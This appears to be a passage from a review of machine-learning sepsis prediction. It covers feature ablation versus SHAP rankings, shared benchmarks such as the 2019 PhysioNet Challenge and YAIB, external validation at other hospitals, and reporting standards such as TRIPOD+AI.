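For XGBoost on vital signs, an accuracy of 0.826, recall of 0.740 and precision of 0.173 imply that 4.6% of test cases were positive. The same calculation gives 4.6% for the combined feature set but 2.7% for the record alone. The vital-sign and combined results therefore probably come from the same test set, and the record-only results from a different one. So LightGBM's fall from 0.911 to 0.895 when it received more features is not evidence that the extra features did harm.

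These shares are also far below the 19.8% of patients who had sepsis, so the test cases can't be patients. They may be hospital visits. The paper reports that 70% of the data went to training and 30% to testing, but not whether all of a patient's visits were in the same set. If some patients had visits in both sets, all nine AUROCs may be too high.

The gain of about 0.05 also reflects more than blood chemistry. According to the methods, the record set includes age, sex and the first vital signs, although the results table describes it as demographics and laboratory tests. The researchers also deliberately left missing values in place as a signal. A lactate result within an hour of arrival usually means that someone suspected serious illness, and Prasad's figures show how well that information alone can rank patients.

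*AI-powered skin spectral imaging enables instant sepsis diagnosis and outcome prediction*, a 2025 study, reports an AUROC of 0.80 using images of the palm taken with a camera that records many wavelengths of light. Adding 33 clinical measurements from the first hour raised the AUROC to 0.90, and then adding 12 laboratory values raised it to 0.94. But the laboratory values were usually available within ten hours of admission rather than within one, so adding them changes the time of prediction as well as the features. The model without them still uses more than vital signs, because the first-hour data include blood gases and drug doses.

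*Intelligent Prediction Platform for Sepsis Risk Based on Real-Time Dynamic Temporal Features*, also from 2025, tested a single blood value, glucose. The researchers conclude that the model with frequent glucose readings predicts better, but it scored 0.76 against 0.75, with almost identical intervals. Only an interval for the paired difference could support their conclusion.

More specific tests have produced larger gains. *Sequential Application of Time-Stratified Demographic, Vital, Clinical–Laboratory, and Microbiology Variables*, a 2026 study, added variables in the order a hospital would get them. The best AUROC was 0.78 (0.74–0.82) with routine laboratory data from the first one to three hours and 0.86 (0.82–0.89) with SeptiCyte RAPID, a blood test of gene activity in the immune response. An older result for routine tests, from a 2021 model cited in the contrastive-learning paper,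 falls in the middle of the recent ones. That model reached an AUROC of 0.89 with vital signs and demographic details and 0.92 with laboratory values.

On this evidence, routine laboratory values add between 0 and 0.05 to the AUROC. Changing the onset rule or the mix of patients shifts the AUROC by at least as much.

### Why importance rankings do not replace ablation

Many papers rank features instead of reporting an ablation, often using SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) values, which divide one prediction among the features. To calculate a feature's SHAP value, the method adds the features one at a time, records how much the prediction changes when it adds this one, and averages that change over all possible orders. The ranking is based on the average absolute value of each feature's SHAP values over many patients.

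Feature importance rankings measure how much each feature moves the model's predictions, so a feature can rank high even if it moves them in the wrong direction. An ablation measures how removing the feature changes accuracy on new patients.

The rankings are most misleading when features are correlated, as they nearly always are in hospital records. Suppose lactate has an average share of 0.30 and breathing rate 0.20. If the dataset gains a second column with the same lactate values from another machine, and the model uses both columns equally, each gets 0.15 and breathing rate ranks first. But deleting one lactate column doesn't reduce performance, and deleting both reduces it more than deleting breathing rate does. The ranking correctly describes how the model uses the columns, but it is a misleading guide to which measurements a hospital could do without.

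The four main predictors by SHAP in Hwang's model include both the difference between the oxygen pressures in the lungs and in arterial blood and the ratio of those pressures. Both features are calculated from the same two numbers, so they share credit that would otherwise go to one feature.

In the CHoRUS study, mean temperature and mean systolic pressure from the monitor were among the leading features of the combined model. But the model retrained without any monitor data scored 0.913, compared with 0.922 for the combined model, while the model without the patient record scored 0.871. The first comparison isn't strictly paired, for the reason given above. The monitor data probably added little because the record already has the patient's first temperature and blood pressure, which are correlated with the hourly means and can stand in for them.

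A feature's rank also depends on which other features are in the list. In the time-stratified study, procalcitonin was the most important variable in every search that excluded the SeptiCyte RAPID gene test. When the gene test was available, it contributed most, along with the site of infection and the SIRS signs. Procalcitonin was still as good a marker of infection, but the model could get much of the same information from the gene test.

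Some teams remove correlated features before ranking the rest. *Machine Learning Model for Sepsis Prediction in Prolonged and Chronic Critical Illness* (Yadgarov, Rebrova and colleagues, 2026) calculated an hourly average, minimum and maximum for each vital sign, dropped one of any two features with a correlation of 0.9 or more, and ranked the remaining features by SHAP. Breathing rate, age, heart rate and temperature ranked highest. Removing near-duplicates stops them from splitting importance between them, though pairs with a correlation of 0.8 still split it. A dropped feature has no rank, and a reader may take its absence to mean that it carries no information.

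Another shortcut is masking, which removes a feature's values from a trained model's input without retraining the model. The contrastive-learning study set one vital sign at a time to zero and measured the error in the predicted onset time as a share of the record's length. The error was 0.11 with all six signs, 0.18 without temperature and 0.12 without breathing rate. The model had learned to rely on temperature, and retraining it on the other five signs might recover much of the lost accuracy, since fever tends to raise the heart rate too. Masking is therefore useful for estimating what happens when a thermometer fails in a running system, but not for estimating what temperature adds to a feature set.

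Ablation can also mislead if a team removes correlated features one by one. Each lactate column in the example above would appear worthless. Removing whole groups, such as everything from one blood sample or every version of blood pressure, and retraining avoids this. *Machine Learning Models for Sepsis* shows how much the grouping can matter. For sepsis, the researchers removed only the severity scores, and the AUROC hardly changed, probably because the measurements behind the scores stayed in. For septic shock, they also removed the variables in the diagnostic criteria, and the AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.734.

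It also helps to report both the gain in performance from adding each feature group to the vital signs and the loss from removing it from the full set. If adding laboratory values to vital signs improves performance by 0.05, but removing them from a model that also has drugs and nursing scores lowers it by only 0.01, most of their information is available elsewhere in the record. The 0.05 is the more relevant figure for a hospital that lacks those other features.

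## Testing models on shared datasets and at other hospitals

An ablation compares feature sets within one team's data, but comparing models from different teams requires the same test conditions. A benchmark provides these conditions through a public dataset and rules for using it. A complete benchmark fixes the patients, the label, the features and the score. It works best when the organisers also keep the test patients' data hidden, so that nobody can tune a model to it.

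Using the same public database does not by itself make studies comparable. Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2021) point out in *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* that anyone can download MIMIC-IV or eICU, but each team then chooses its own prediction tasks and data processing. They built a benchmark from HiRID that includes the code for processing the data and creating the labels.

Even with a complete benchmark, each team still chooses the algorithm, its tuning, the derived features and usually how to handle missing values, so the benchmark is good for comparing algorithms. It can't measure the value of a variable that isn't on its list, and a good result doesn't show that a model will work at a hospital outside the dataset.

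### The 2019 Challenge

The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2019 came close to an ideal test of competing models. Its organisers released hourly records of 40,336 intensive-care patients from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and Emory University Hospital in Atlanta, all with the same 40 variables, which COMPOSER later adopted. They labelled the patients by Sepsis-3 and set onset at whichever came first, suspected infection or organ dysfunction. Teams submitted programs, which the organisers ran on withheld records from the same two hospitals and from a third that had supplied no training data.

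The score rewarded early alerts. For every hour of each patient's record, a program either raised an alert or did not, and it gained or lost points accordingly.

| Hour | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours before onset | 0 | 0 |
| 9 hours before onset | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 hours before onset | 1 | 0 |
| At onset | 0.33 | −1.33 |
| 3 hours after onset | 0 | −2 |
| Any hour, patient without sepsis | −0.05 | 0 |

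A program also lost 0.05 points for an alert more than 12 hours before onset. The organisers rescaled the total points so that a program that never raised an alert scored 0 and a perfect one scored 1. One alert six hours before onset offset 20 hours of false alarms. However, patients without sepsis contribute most of the hours, so false alarms add up quickly.

The winning entry, by James Morrill and colleagues, scored 0.36 on the whole test set. It scored about 0.43 at each of the two hospitals that had supplied training data, but at the third it scored below zero, which is the score for never raising an alert. The model may still have ranked the third hospital's patients well, because the score also depends on the alert threshold, and a threshold that suits the training hospitals in Boston and Atlanta can produce far too many alarms elsewhere. AUROC would not have shown that problem because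 it doesn't depend on a threshold.

Later papers usually have only the public records, so they lack the most informative part of the test. A team that mixes the two public hospitals and splits the patients at random tests its model on hospitals that were also in the training data. Sepsis was more common in the Boston records (about 9% of patients) than in Atlanta's (about 6%). A pooled AUROC compares some Boston patients with Atlanta patients, so a model can score slightly higher just by identifying the hospital from its measurement patterns.

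Several other traps are specific to this dataset:

- The label column switches to "sepsis" six hours before onset. A team that takes the switch for the onset and predicts six hours ahead of it is really predicting 12 hours ahead.
- The Boston patients come from MIMIC-III. A model trained on MIMIC-III and "externally validated" on the Challenge data may meet the same patients again.
- The public files include neither antibiotics nor cultures, so nobody can repeat a comparison under another onset rule.
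- Teams choose their own subsets and scores, as the contrastive-learning study with six vital signs did.

The phrase "tested on the 2019 Challenge data" can describe different tests. A result is directly comparable with the original entries only if the organisers ran the program on the hidden patient data.

### Five databases and one feature list

Moor, Bennet and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Sepsis in Multi-Site, Multi-National Intensive Care Cohorts Using Deep Learning*, tested how well sepsis models trained on some databases perform on others. (Moor also led a separate 2021 review of intensive-care models.) They combined MIMIC-III, eICU, HiRID, AmsterdamUMCdb and the Emory part of the Challenge data, leaving out the Boston part because MIMIC-III already covered it. The combined data had 156,309 stays from three countries, 17.1% of them with sepsis.

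For the first four databases, they used ricu to extract hourly medians of 59 vital signs and laboratory values, plus four fixed details such as age. They left out antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), so that a model could not simply wait for clinicians to begin treatment. For the neural networks, the 59 variables became 190 features:

59 values + 59 markers for missing values + 59 counts of measurements + 9 derived features + 4 fixed details = 190

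The four fixed details were then dropped from the main model, a self-attention neural network, because they slightly worsened its results. Simpler algorithms used 1,269 features calculated from the same variables, including averages and extremes over the past 4, 8 and 16 hours.

The counts bring back some of the clinical suspicion that the team had tried to keep out. When Moor and colleagues trained models on counts alone, counts of laboratory tests were informative, and counts of vital signs were much less so.

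The sepsis label also differed slightly between databases. HiRID has no records of body-fluid samples and eICU has few, so for those databases the team accepted repeated antibiotics as evidence of infection. To check this substitute, they applied both rules where the records allowed it and divided the number of patients who met both by the number who met at least one. This overlap was 0.69 in MIMIC-III but only 0.42 in Amsterdam, where most patients had come from surgery and many received antibiotics as a precaution. Among Amsterdam's non-surgical patients it was 0.78. Testing a HiRID-trained model on MIMIC-III therefore changes the definition of the label as well as the patients.

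The share of patients with sepsis ranged from 8% in eICU and Amsterdam to 37% in HiRID, which would have made PPVs impossible to compare. The team therefore resampled the test patients so that 17% had sepsis in every database. Amsterdam's 8% also depends on the study's rules, since Williams and colleagues found sepsis in 45.4% of its emergency admissions. The team excluded patients whose sepsis began in their first four hours of intensive care, which probably explains much of the difference.

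Each model could raise only one alarm per stay, when its score first passed the threshold. For the external test, the team ran the models trained on the other three databases on each patient and used the highest score.

| Average over four databases | Tested on the training database | Tested on a new database |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.847 | 0.761 |
| PPV at 80% sensitivity | 39% | 29% |
| Median warning before onset | 3.7 hours | 1.8 hours |

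The drop in PPV from 39% to 29% means many more false alarms, though Moor and colleagues call it minor. Of 100 patients, 17 have sepsis and the model catches 13.6 of them. At a PPV of 39%, there would be about 21 false alarms among the other 83 patients, compared with about 33 at 29%. Staff would also have only half as much warning time.

Taking the highest of three scores worked at least as well as the best single outside model, which a hospital couldn't have identified in advance. Training one model on the combined data didn't improve performance further, so hospitals could share trained models rather than patient records. In the 2023 journal version, which left out Emory, the researchers also adjusted the models with 10% of the new database's data. This raised the AUROC from 0.761 to 0.807, recovering a little over half of the loss.

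The study also tested larger feature sets on MIMIC-III and the Amsterdam data, adding features from wavelets, which break a signal into patterns at different time scales, and from path signatures, which summarise the shape of a time series. Neither improved prediction significantly with any of three algorithms. Morrill's winning Challenge entry had relied on signatures, so a type of derived feature that helps on one benchmark may add little on another.

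Emory needed separate treatment because its files contain only 35 of the 59 variables, with albumin, ionised calcium and creatine kinase among those missing. Models trained on Emory's patients alone had AUROCs of about 0.59 to 0.62 on eICU with all four algorithms. The shorter variable list, Emory's own label and the small number of septic patients (1,050) could each have contributed, and the study doesn't separate their effects.

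### Benchmarks as software

The Challenge gave teams finished files. *Yet Another ICU Benchmark* (2023), or YAIB, by Robin van de Water and colleagues, instead provides software that selects patients from the public databases, harmonises their records, assigns labels and trains models. It covers MIMIC, eICU, HiRID and AmsterdamUMCdb, and its tasks, which include sepsis, all use the same 52 features. A team can add a new algorithm and leave everything else unchanged.

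Van de Water and colleagues found that the choice of database, patients and data processing often changed performance more than the type of model did. They also varied the sepsis label and left out features, which their framework, YAIB, let them do without rewriting the rest of the study. Because YAIB is so flexible, a study that uses it is incompletely described unless the team gives the software version and every setting it changed.

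YAIB's own cross-database experiment tested models for predicting death, not sepsis, but other work suggests that a sepsis model would lose accuracy too. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues found that early-warning models tend to be less reliable at new hospitals, even with carefully harmonised data. The Berlin team's neural network had an AUROC 0.17 lower on their own hospital's patients than on MIMIC-IV. This is about twice the average drop in Moor's study, though the Berlin model came from a single database and Moor's external result combined three.

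The MIMIC-Sepsis benchmark (Huang, Yang and Rahmani, October 2025) can't be used to test models that predict the onset of sepsis, because all 35,239 of its intensive-care stays, selected from MIMIC-IV, involve patients with sepsis. Calculating an AUROC for onset also requires patients without sepsis. The benchmark's tasks are to predict death in hospital, length of stay, septic shock and the need for vasopressors.

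The MIMIC-Sepsis benchmark uses a fixed set of vital signs, laboratory values, demographic details and treatments in four-hour steps, from 24 hours before suspected infection to 72 hours after it. It leaves out variables with more than 80% of their values missing. Unlike Moor's list, it includes fluids, vasopressors, antibiotics and ventilation. Huang and colleagues trained each model with and without these treatments, which provides a useful ablation.

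| AUROC without treatments → with treatments | Linear model | LSTM | Transformer (attention-based network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.844 → 0.845 | 0.825 → 0.838 | 0.864 → 0.863 |
| Septic shock in the next 24 hours | 0.876 → 0.881 | 0.879 → 0.885 | 0.919 → 0.925 |
| Need for vasopressors in the next 24 hours | 0.823 → 0.924 | 0.779 → 0.911 | 0.810 → 0.927 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that adding treatments as features substantially improves performance, especially for the transformer. Their tables show a substantial improvement only for predicting vasopressor need, where the LSTM gained most (0.132 in the tables, but 0.112 in the text). This improvement is fairly easy to explain, since a patient who is receiving a vasopressor now will probably still need one within the next day. The treatment feature is close to an earlier measurement of the outcome, so the gain of 0.10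 to 0.13 is weak evidence of how much treatments would improve a model that predicts sepsis.

Two data processing choices affect anyone who reuses the files. The rule for suspected infection accepts either antibiotics or a positive culture, whereas the usual Sepsis-3 rule requires both antibiotics and a culture, and about a third of the patients have no antibiotics on record. The pipeline also fills some gaps by linear interpolation, which estimates missing values from those before and after the gap. If the later value comes after the moment of prediction, the model receives information that would not yet be available. Filling gaps with the last known value instead would remove that risk.

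### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

A new hospital can run a finished model unchanged or train the same design on its own records, as hospitals do with version 2 of Epic's model. Strictly speaking, only a test of the unchanged model is external validation. Testing a retrained model shows whether the design and training method work elsewhere. Even with local training, version 2's performance varied a good deal between health systems, and Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to validate it before use.

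Sepsis Watch is a recurrent neural network that Duke University trained on its patients from 2014 and 2015 and has used in routine care since November 2018. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 emergency encounters from 2020 and 2021 at Summa Health, a community hospital system in Ohio. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, describes the method. The team kept Duke's label, which requires two SIRS signs, a blood culture order and a sign of organ damage. The model made hourly predictions, an alert counted as correct if the patient met the label within 12 hours, and each alert suppressed further ones for eight hours.

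| Emergency department | Akron City | Barberton | Green (stand-alone) | Wadsworth (stand-alone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 121,131 | 48,244 | 22,893 | 12,737 |
| Share with sepsis | 3.8% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| AUROC | 0.919 | 0.906 | 0.960 | 0.928 |
| AUPRC | 0.252 | 0.248 | 0.177 | 0.216 |
| PPV at 60% sensitivity | 24% | 23% | 16% | 20% |

Sepsis Watch has its highest AUROC and its lowest AUPRC at Green. Sepsis is rarest there, which lowers the AUPRC. Half of the patients leave within about two and a half hours, so most patients without sepsis are probably easy to recognise, which would raise the AUROC. A hospital that compared departments by AUROC alone would conclude that Sepsis Watch works best at Green, where its alarms are most often wrong.

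Valan and colleagues conclude that the model kept its performance, but how well it did so depends on which Duke figure is used as the baseline. The earlier version gives AUROCs of 0.882 on held-out patients, 0.943 on later patients, and 0.83 in the discussion. Summa's AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96 is clearly higher than 0.83 and roughly level with 0.943. The AUPRC was 0.257 at Duke and about 0.24 at Summa, which suggests little change, though these figures are comparable only if sepsis was about equally common at both.

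The reported number of alerts also needs checking before a hospital uses it to plan staffing. For Akron City, with the threshold set for a PPV of 20%, the text of the earlier version gives a sensitivity of 76% and seven alerts a day. But the department had 4,639 encounters with sepsis in two years, or 6.3 a day. Catching 76% of them means 4.8 correct alerts a day, which at a PPV of 20% requires about 24 alerts in total. The paper's list of thresholds agrees with the higher number.

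The model uses demographic details, encounter details, diagnoses from the previous 12 months, laboratory results, vital signs and drugs given. For a reader interested in features, the main gap is that Valan and colleagues don't list the individual variables or say which ones Summa had to remap or didn't record. In their description of the patients, only 4.8% of those at Akron City had hypertension on record, although nearly half of American adults have it, and only 3.1% had diabetes. Either most earlier diagnoses were missing from the extract, or the hypertension category covers only some forms of the disease. A list of each input's source and share of missing values, at Duke and at Summa, would have shown which explanation is right. If most diagnoses were missing, the model performed well without them, and it would be worth retraining it without that group to see whether it needs them at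 all.

### Blood counts at five Italian hospitals

*Complete Blood Count and Monocyte Distribution Width–Based Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) provides one of the clearest examples of a missing input. The researchers, from several Italian hospitals and universities, wanted a model that could run on a blood count. Its 19 features were age, sex, the blood count values, C-reactive protein, the ratio of two kinds of white cell, and monocyte distribution width, which measures how much monocytes, another kind of white cell, vary in volume. Only analysers from one manufacturer, Beckman Coulter, report monocyte distribution width.

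The team trained the models in one emergency department and tested them on five other groups of patients.

| Patients | Number | With sepsis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palermo, emergency (training) | 1,809 | 83 (4.6%) | Sepsis-2 |
| Udine, emergency | 938 | 63 (6.7%) | Sepsis-2 |
| Arezzo, emergency, sepsis already suspected | 308 | 76 (24.7%) | Sepsis-3 |
| Padua, intensive care | 2,114 | 709 (33.5%) | Sepsis-3 |
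| Palermo, intensive care | 75 | 22 (29%) | Sepsis-3 |
| Milan, intensive care | 100 | 6 (6%) | Not stated |

The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98 on held-out patients from the Palermo emergency department, depending on the algorithm, and between 0.75 and 0.95 in the external tests. The team calls the external performance consistent because the declines were not statistically significant. The patients, the label and the care setting all changed between tests, so the lower figures can't be attributed to any one of them.

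The internal figures are also less certain than reported. The held-out patients were a quarter of the Palermo group, so only about 21 of them had sepsis. The best reported sensitivity is 0.90, plus or minus 0.03. That margin uses all 452 or so held-out patients as the sample size, but sensitivity is measured only on those with sepsis. With 21 septic patients, the margin is about 0.13. The external tests in Palermo's intensive-care unit and in Milan are weaker still, with 22 and six septic patients.

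Two averages in the description of the patients look like mapping errors. The red cell distribution width, a measure of how much red cells vary in size, averages 48 in Palermo's intensive-care unit and between 14 and 16 everywhere else. Laboratories report it either as a percentage or in femtolitres, where typical values are in the forties, so Palermo's values are almost certainly in femtolitres. In Milan, the average concentration of haemoglobin in red cells is 66, twice the figure elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 327. A misplaced decimal point that produced a single value of about 3,300 among 100 patients would explain both numbers. If the models received these values, the external AUROCs partly reflect how well the data were cleaned.

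Milan's analyser was made by a different manufacturer, Sysmex, and didn't report monocyte distribution width, the most important feature in every model. The team therefore trained a second model on patients from the other hospitals to estimate it from the other features. The estimate adds no new information, since it comes from values the main model already has. PPV fell sharply, which the team attributes to the missing measurement. That is plausible, but Milan had only six septic patients, too few to establish it. Hiding the measurement from the model in Padua would be a much better test, since Padua has 709 septic patients and a Beckman Coulter analyser.

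The team also reports beating COMPOSER. Their data contain no vital signs, so the version they ran lacked eight of COMPOSER's original 40 variables. The comparison may be a fair test of algorithms on blood counts, but it doesn't show how their model compares with the COMPOSER system used in San Diego.

### The objection to fixed lists

A benchmark limited to features that every database can supply contains what hospitals record in common, which isn't necessarily what best predicts sepsis. The list also shrinks as more databases join. Moor's would have fallen from 59 variables to 35 if the team had included Emory throughout. Monocyte distribution width would be left out because most databases don't have it, and procalcitonin, the most influential input of the Sepsis ImmunoScore, isn't part of routine care everywhere. A benchmark may thus favour models that do well on ordinary measurements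 and give researchers no reason to test new ones.

A fixed list of variables is suitable for testing which algorithm makes better use of the same data, because a missing variable harms all the algorithms alike. It is a serious limitation for a hospital choosing a model to install, because the hospital's laboratory may offer more useful measurements than those on the list. Evidence is mixed on how much performance is lost by using a fixed list. More derived features brought no clear benefit in Moor's study, but a new measurement can help, as the SeptiCyte RAPID gene test did.

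One option is to require a core set of features and allow optional extras. Every team would report a result for all patients using only the core features, and a team with an additional measurement would report a second result that includes it. That team would also need to report a core-only result for the patients who have the measurement, because doctors may have ordered it only for patients who worried them. The difference between the AUROCs with and without the extra feature in those patients shows how much it adds, while the core result for all patients remains comparable across studies. Existing work comes close to this. The Sepsis ImmunoScore has mandatory and optional inputs, and Moor's team analysed Emory separately using its shorter feature list. Choosing the core is difficult, because a short one, such as vital signs and age, suits wards and emergency departments but leaves out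 much of what intensive-care units record.

A second reply is to build models that accept missing features, so that each hospital can supply whatever it has. Jagd, DeVries and Winther (2025), in *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, extended YAIB with such a model. It is a transformer that relates measurements to one another both across time and across features, and it treats a gap as a gap without filling it in. They first trained it to forecast the next measurements in two pooled databases, which requires no labels, and then adjusted it on a third to predict death. With eICU as the third database and 1,000 labelled stays, the AUPRC was 0.28, against 0.21 for the same design without the first stage. With 9,000 stays, the figures were 0.35 and 0.32. (The test on MIMIC-III is less clean, because the first stage used MIMIC-IV, which comes from the same hospital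 and partly the same years.)

These results are encouraging for hospitals with few labelled patients, but they don't yet answer the objection. The method requires all the databases to have the same types of measurement, so it can handle a missing lactate value but not a hospital that never measures lactate. Jagd and colleagues also didn't test it on sepsis. The method also seems to learn from which values are missing, and that depends on which tests the hospitals in the training data usually order.

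A model can also abstain from making a prediction. COMPOSER, described by Shashikumar and colleagues, marks a case as indeterminate when too much of the patient's data is missing or the values are unlike those in its training data. The Italian team's models abstained when their confidence was 75% or less. They still made predictions for more than half of the patients in every test, and for more than 70% in all but three. Abstaining protects a hospital whose records don't fit the model, but it makes benchmark results harder to compare. A model that skips the most difficult tenth of patients will usually have a higher AUROC than one that scores everybody, for the same reason that removing one hard patient helped in the eight-patient example. Teams that allow abstentions therefore need to report how many patients the model skipped and how many of those had sepsis.

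## Reporting a model so that others can rebuild it

A reader who wants to check an abstention rate, an exclusion rule or the value of a feature has only what the team published, which is often too little to rebuild the model. The best measurement of this problem is for models that predict death in intensive care, not sepsis.

### Rebuilding 28 published studies

Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, tried to recreate published studies from their descriptions alone. All of the studies used MIMIC, so the raw records were almost identical. The team kept 28 studies, which contained 38 experiments, and treated each experiment the same way:

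1. They removed children, invalid records, organ donors and stays under four hours.
2. They applied the paper's own exclusion rules. Sometimes they added a rule that the paper seemed to imply, usually a minimum stay.
3. They extracted one standard set of features from the time window that the paper used.
4. They trained a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model, without tuning either, and compared the number of patients, the share who died and the AUROC with the published figures.

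In half of the experiments, the rebuilt group was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. (The ACES paper's summary, that the numbers differed by up to 25%, understates this.) The largest gap was 11,767 patients. These are six of the experiments:

| What the model predicted | Patients, published → rebuilt | Share who died, published → rebuilt | AUROC, published → rebuilt (boosted trees) |
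|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, patients with clinical notes | 10,202 → 21,969 | Not given → 13.5% | 0.812 → 0.878 |
| Death in hospital, medical intensive care | 9,683 → 18,396 | 10.7% → 14.7% | 0.880 → 0.933 |
| Death in hospital, bleeding around the brain | 223 → 350 | 25.6% → 24.9% | 0.958 → 0.893 |
| Death within 30 days of leaving intensive care | 10,066 → 10,696 | 17.0% → 6.4% | 0.879 → 0.855 |
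| Death within 30 days of leaving hospital | 18,412 → 27,747 | 3.4% → 17.1% | 0.860 → 0.929 |
| Death in hospital, data from a 2012 competition | 4,000 → 4,000 | 13.9% → 14.4% | 0.818 → 0.846 |

A matching patient count is weak evidence of a successful rebuild. The competition data match exactly in size because the organisers had already chosen the patients. Johnson and colleagues call the group in the fourth row one of their most faithful reconstructions, and they credit the PhD thesis that described it in full. Yet 17.0% of patients died in one version and 6.4% in the other, so the two teams must have defined either the patients or the outcome differently.

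For several studies of death after discharge, the team suspects that the original researchers excluded everyone who died in hospital but thought the rule too obvious to state. Other descriptions were ambiguous. "Medical intensive care patients" can mean patients in a medical unit or patients under the care of a medical team, and some patients are in only one group. A specific rule, such as requiring at least one heart rate reading, was much more useful than "excluded patients missing data".

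The boosted trees equalled or beat the best published AUROC in 82% of cases, and logistic regression did so in 64%. Johnson and colleagues take this as a sign that data extraction matters more than the brief mention it usually gets would suggest. They acknowledge that the comparison is rough because the original and rebuilt patient groups differ. If a rebuilt group includes hospital deaths that the original left out, the rebuilt model probably had an easier task. Many of the original teams were also testing a new method and used mortality only as a check.

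The team contacted none of the original researchers because it wanted to test the papers themselves. Only three of the 28 papers had public code. Eight years later, *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025), a review, still lists vague patient criteria, missing training settings and unpublished processing scripts as the main obstacles.

The closest work on sepsis is a smaller 2026 study, *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups*, which compared eight algorithms on MIMIC-IV patients in 27 groups defined by their other illnesses. The researchers audited their own code and found that they had labelled sepsis by billing codes instead of Sepsis-3. They could not verify that every feature came from before the first admission with a sepsis code, or establish how the validation of the five tree-based models had worked. An outsider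 with only the paper has little chance of recovering details that the team could not recover from its own files.

Published sepsis labels also differ in how easily they can be reproduced. *Rare Event Early Detection* (2026), which introduces a dataset of sepsis in trauma patients, compares two of them. The label from AI Clinician, an earlier project on MIMIC-III, has open code, but it tends to select a larger and less ill group, with more false positives. PhysioNet's label has stricter requirements for blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics, but no open code. Researchers must therefore choose between a label that is easier to reproduce and one that is probably closer to Sepsis-3. The maintainers of MIMIC have since released their own code for Sepsis-3, which should help.

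### What TRIPOD+AI asks authors to report

Reporting guidelines are meant to prevent such gaps. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the current guideline for prediction models in medicine. It has 27 main items, divided into 52 subitems, and replaces a 2015 version written mainly for regression models. Six groups of items matter most to someone who wants to rebuild a sepsis model.

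- **Predictors (9a–9c).** Authors describe how they chose their first list of features and whether they dropped any before building the model. They define every feature, including how and when staff measured it. If a feature depends on someone's judgement, as the Glasgow Coma Scale does, they describe the people who assessed it.
- **Missing data (11).** Authors explain how they handled missing values and why they left out any data.
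- **Outcome (8a–8c).** Authors define the outcome and the prediction horizon, explain how and when they assessed the outcome, and give their reasons for choosing it. They also report who made any subjective judgements and whether those people were blinded.
- **Data (18e).** Authors state whether the study data are available.
- **Code (18f).** Authors do the same for the analysis code, including the code that cleans the data and builds the features.
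- **Full model (22).** Authors give enough detail for other people to calculate predictions for new patients, and they state any restrictions on access.

Items 18f and 22 are easy to confuse. In their *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories* (2026), Pollard, Sounack and colleagues distinguish the code that produced a study's results from the trained model that scores new patients. If a team releases only the trained model, others can run it but can't retrain it with lactate left out, and they have to guess how to prepare its inputs.

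Collins and colleagues describe the items as a minimum and point authors to supplements and public repositories when a journal limits space. The checklist doesn't prescribe methods or measure quality. A team can satisfy item 18f by stating that its code is not available.

### From a methods sentence to a specification

A typical sentence in a methods section is "We extracted vital signs from the previous six hours, removed outliers and imputed missing values." Many reviewers would accept it under items 9b and 11, but it isn't specific enough for a reader to reproduce any of the feature values.

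Suppose the model makes a prediction at 14:00, and a patient's record has these heart rates:

| Time of reading | 09:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 | 12:00 | 13:00 | 13:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats per minute | 88 | 92 | 131 | 104 | 98 | 118 (entered at 14:20) |

The feature "heart rate" could be 131 (the highest), 105 (the mean), 118 (the latest) or 98 (the latest reading that was in the record at 14:00). If the outlier rule removes 131, the highest becomes 118. All of these fit the sentence. Four summaries, three outlier rules and four ways to fill gaps would already allow 48 versions of one column.

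A usable specification of one feature might look like this. The codes are real, but the choices are only an example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | `hr_max_6h`, the highest hourly heart rate of the past six hours |
| Code | Item 220045 in MIMIC-IV; column "heartrate" in eICU |
| Unit | Beats per minute, no conversion |
| Source | Bedside monitor values, as each database stores them |
| Window | From six hours before the prediction (included) to the prediction time (excluded) |
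| Summary | Median of each hour, then the highest of those medians |
| Plausible range | 20 to 300; drop other readings before taking the medians |
| Missing values | If the window is empty, use the last hourly median from the 24 hours before it; if there is none, use 86, the median of the training patients |
| Availability | Use a reading only if the system had stored it by the prediction time |
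| Tags | Physiology; not part of a Sepsis-3 label, but part of a SIRS-based one |

For the patient above, this can only give 131. The fixed value of 86 matters because a team that recalculated the median on its own patients would give the model slightly different inputs. A definition from a data dictionary such as C2D2 can fill several of these fields, though usually not the window.

Johnson and colleagues' own feature list is a good shorter example. For each vital sign, they took the lowest, highest, first and last value in the window. For laboratory tests, they took the first and last value and started the window 24 hours earlier, because staff order those tests less often. They recorded urine output as a total. Glucose appears three times, once each for finger-prick, blood gas analyser and main laboratory measurements. The list doesn't include plausible ranges, but the team released its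 code, where a reader can look for them.

### A template for the whole feature set

Some information applies to the whole feature set rather than to any one feature. The template below pairs each part with the closest TRIPOD+AI item.

| Part | What to write | Item |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Name, version and date of the model | 22 |
| Candidates | Where the first list came from, what the team dropped and why | 9a |
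| Features | One specification like the one above for each feature, in a file that software can read | 9b |
| Counts | Number of variables, number of features made from them, and the sum that connects the two | 12b |
| Processing | The order of cleaning, summarising, filling and rescaling, and which patients the team used to calculate the settings | 7, 12b |
| Missing values | The rule for each feature, the share missing, and any patients the team excluded for missing data | 11, 20b |
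| Treatments | Which treatments patients received, and whether the model uses them | 6c |
| Label | Infection rule, SOFA version and baseline, onset rule, early exclusions and prediction horizon | 8a |
| New hospitals | Which features had a different source, or no source, at each test site | 16, 20c |
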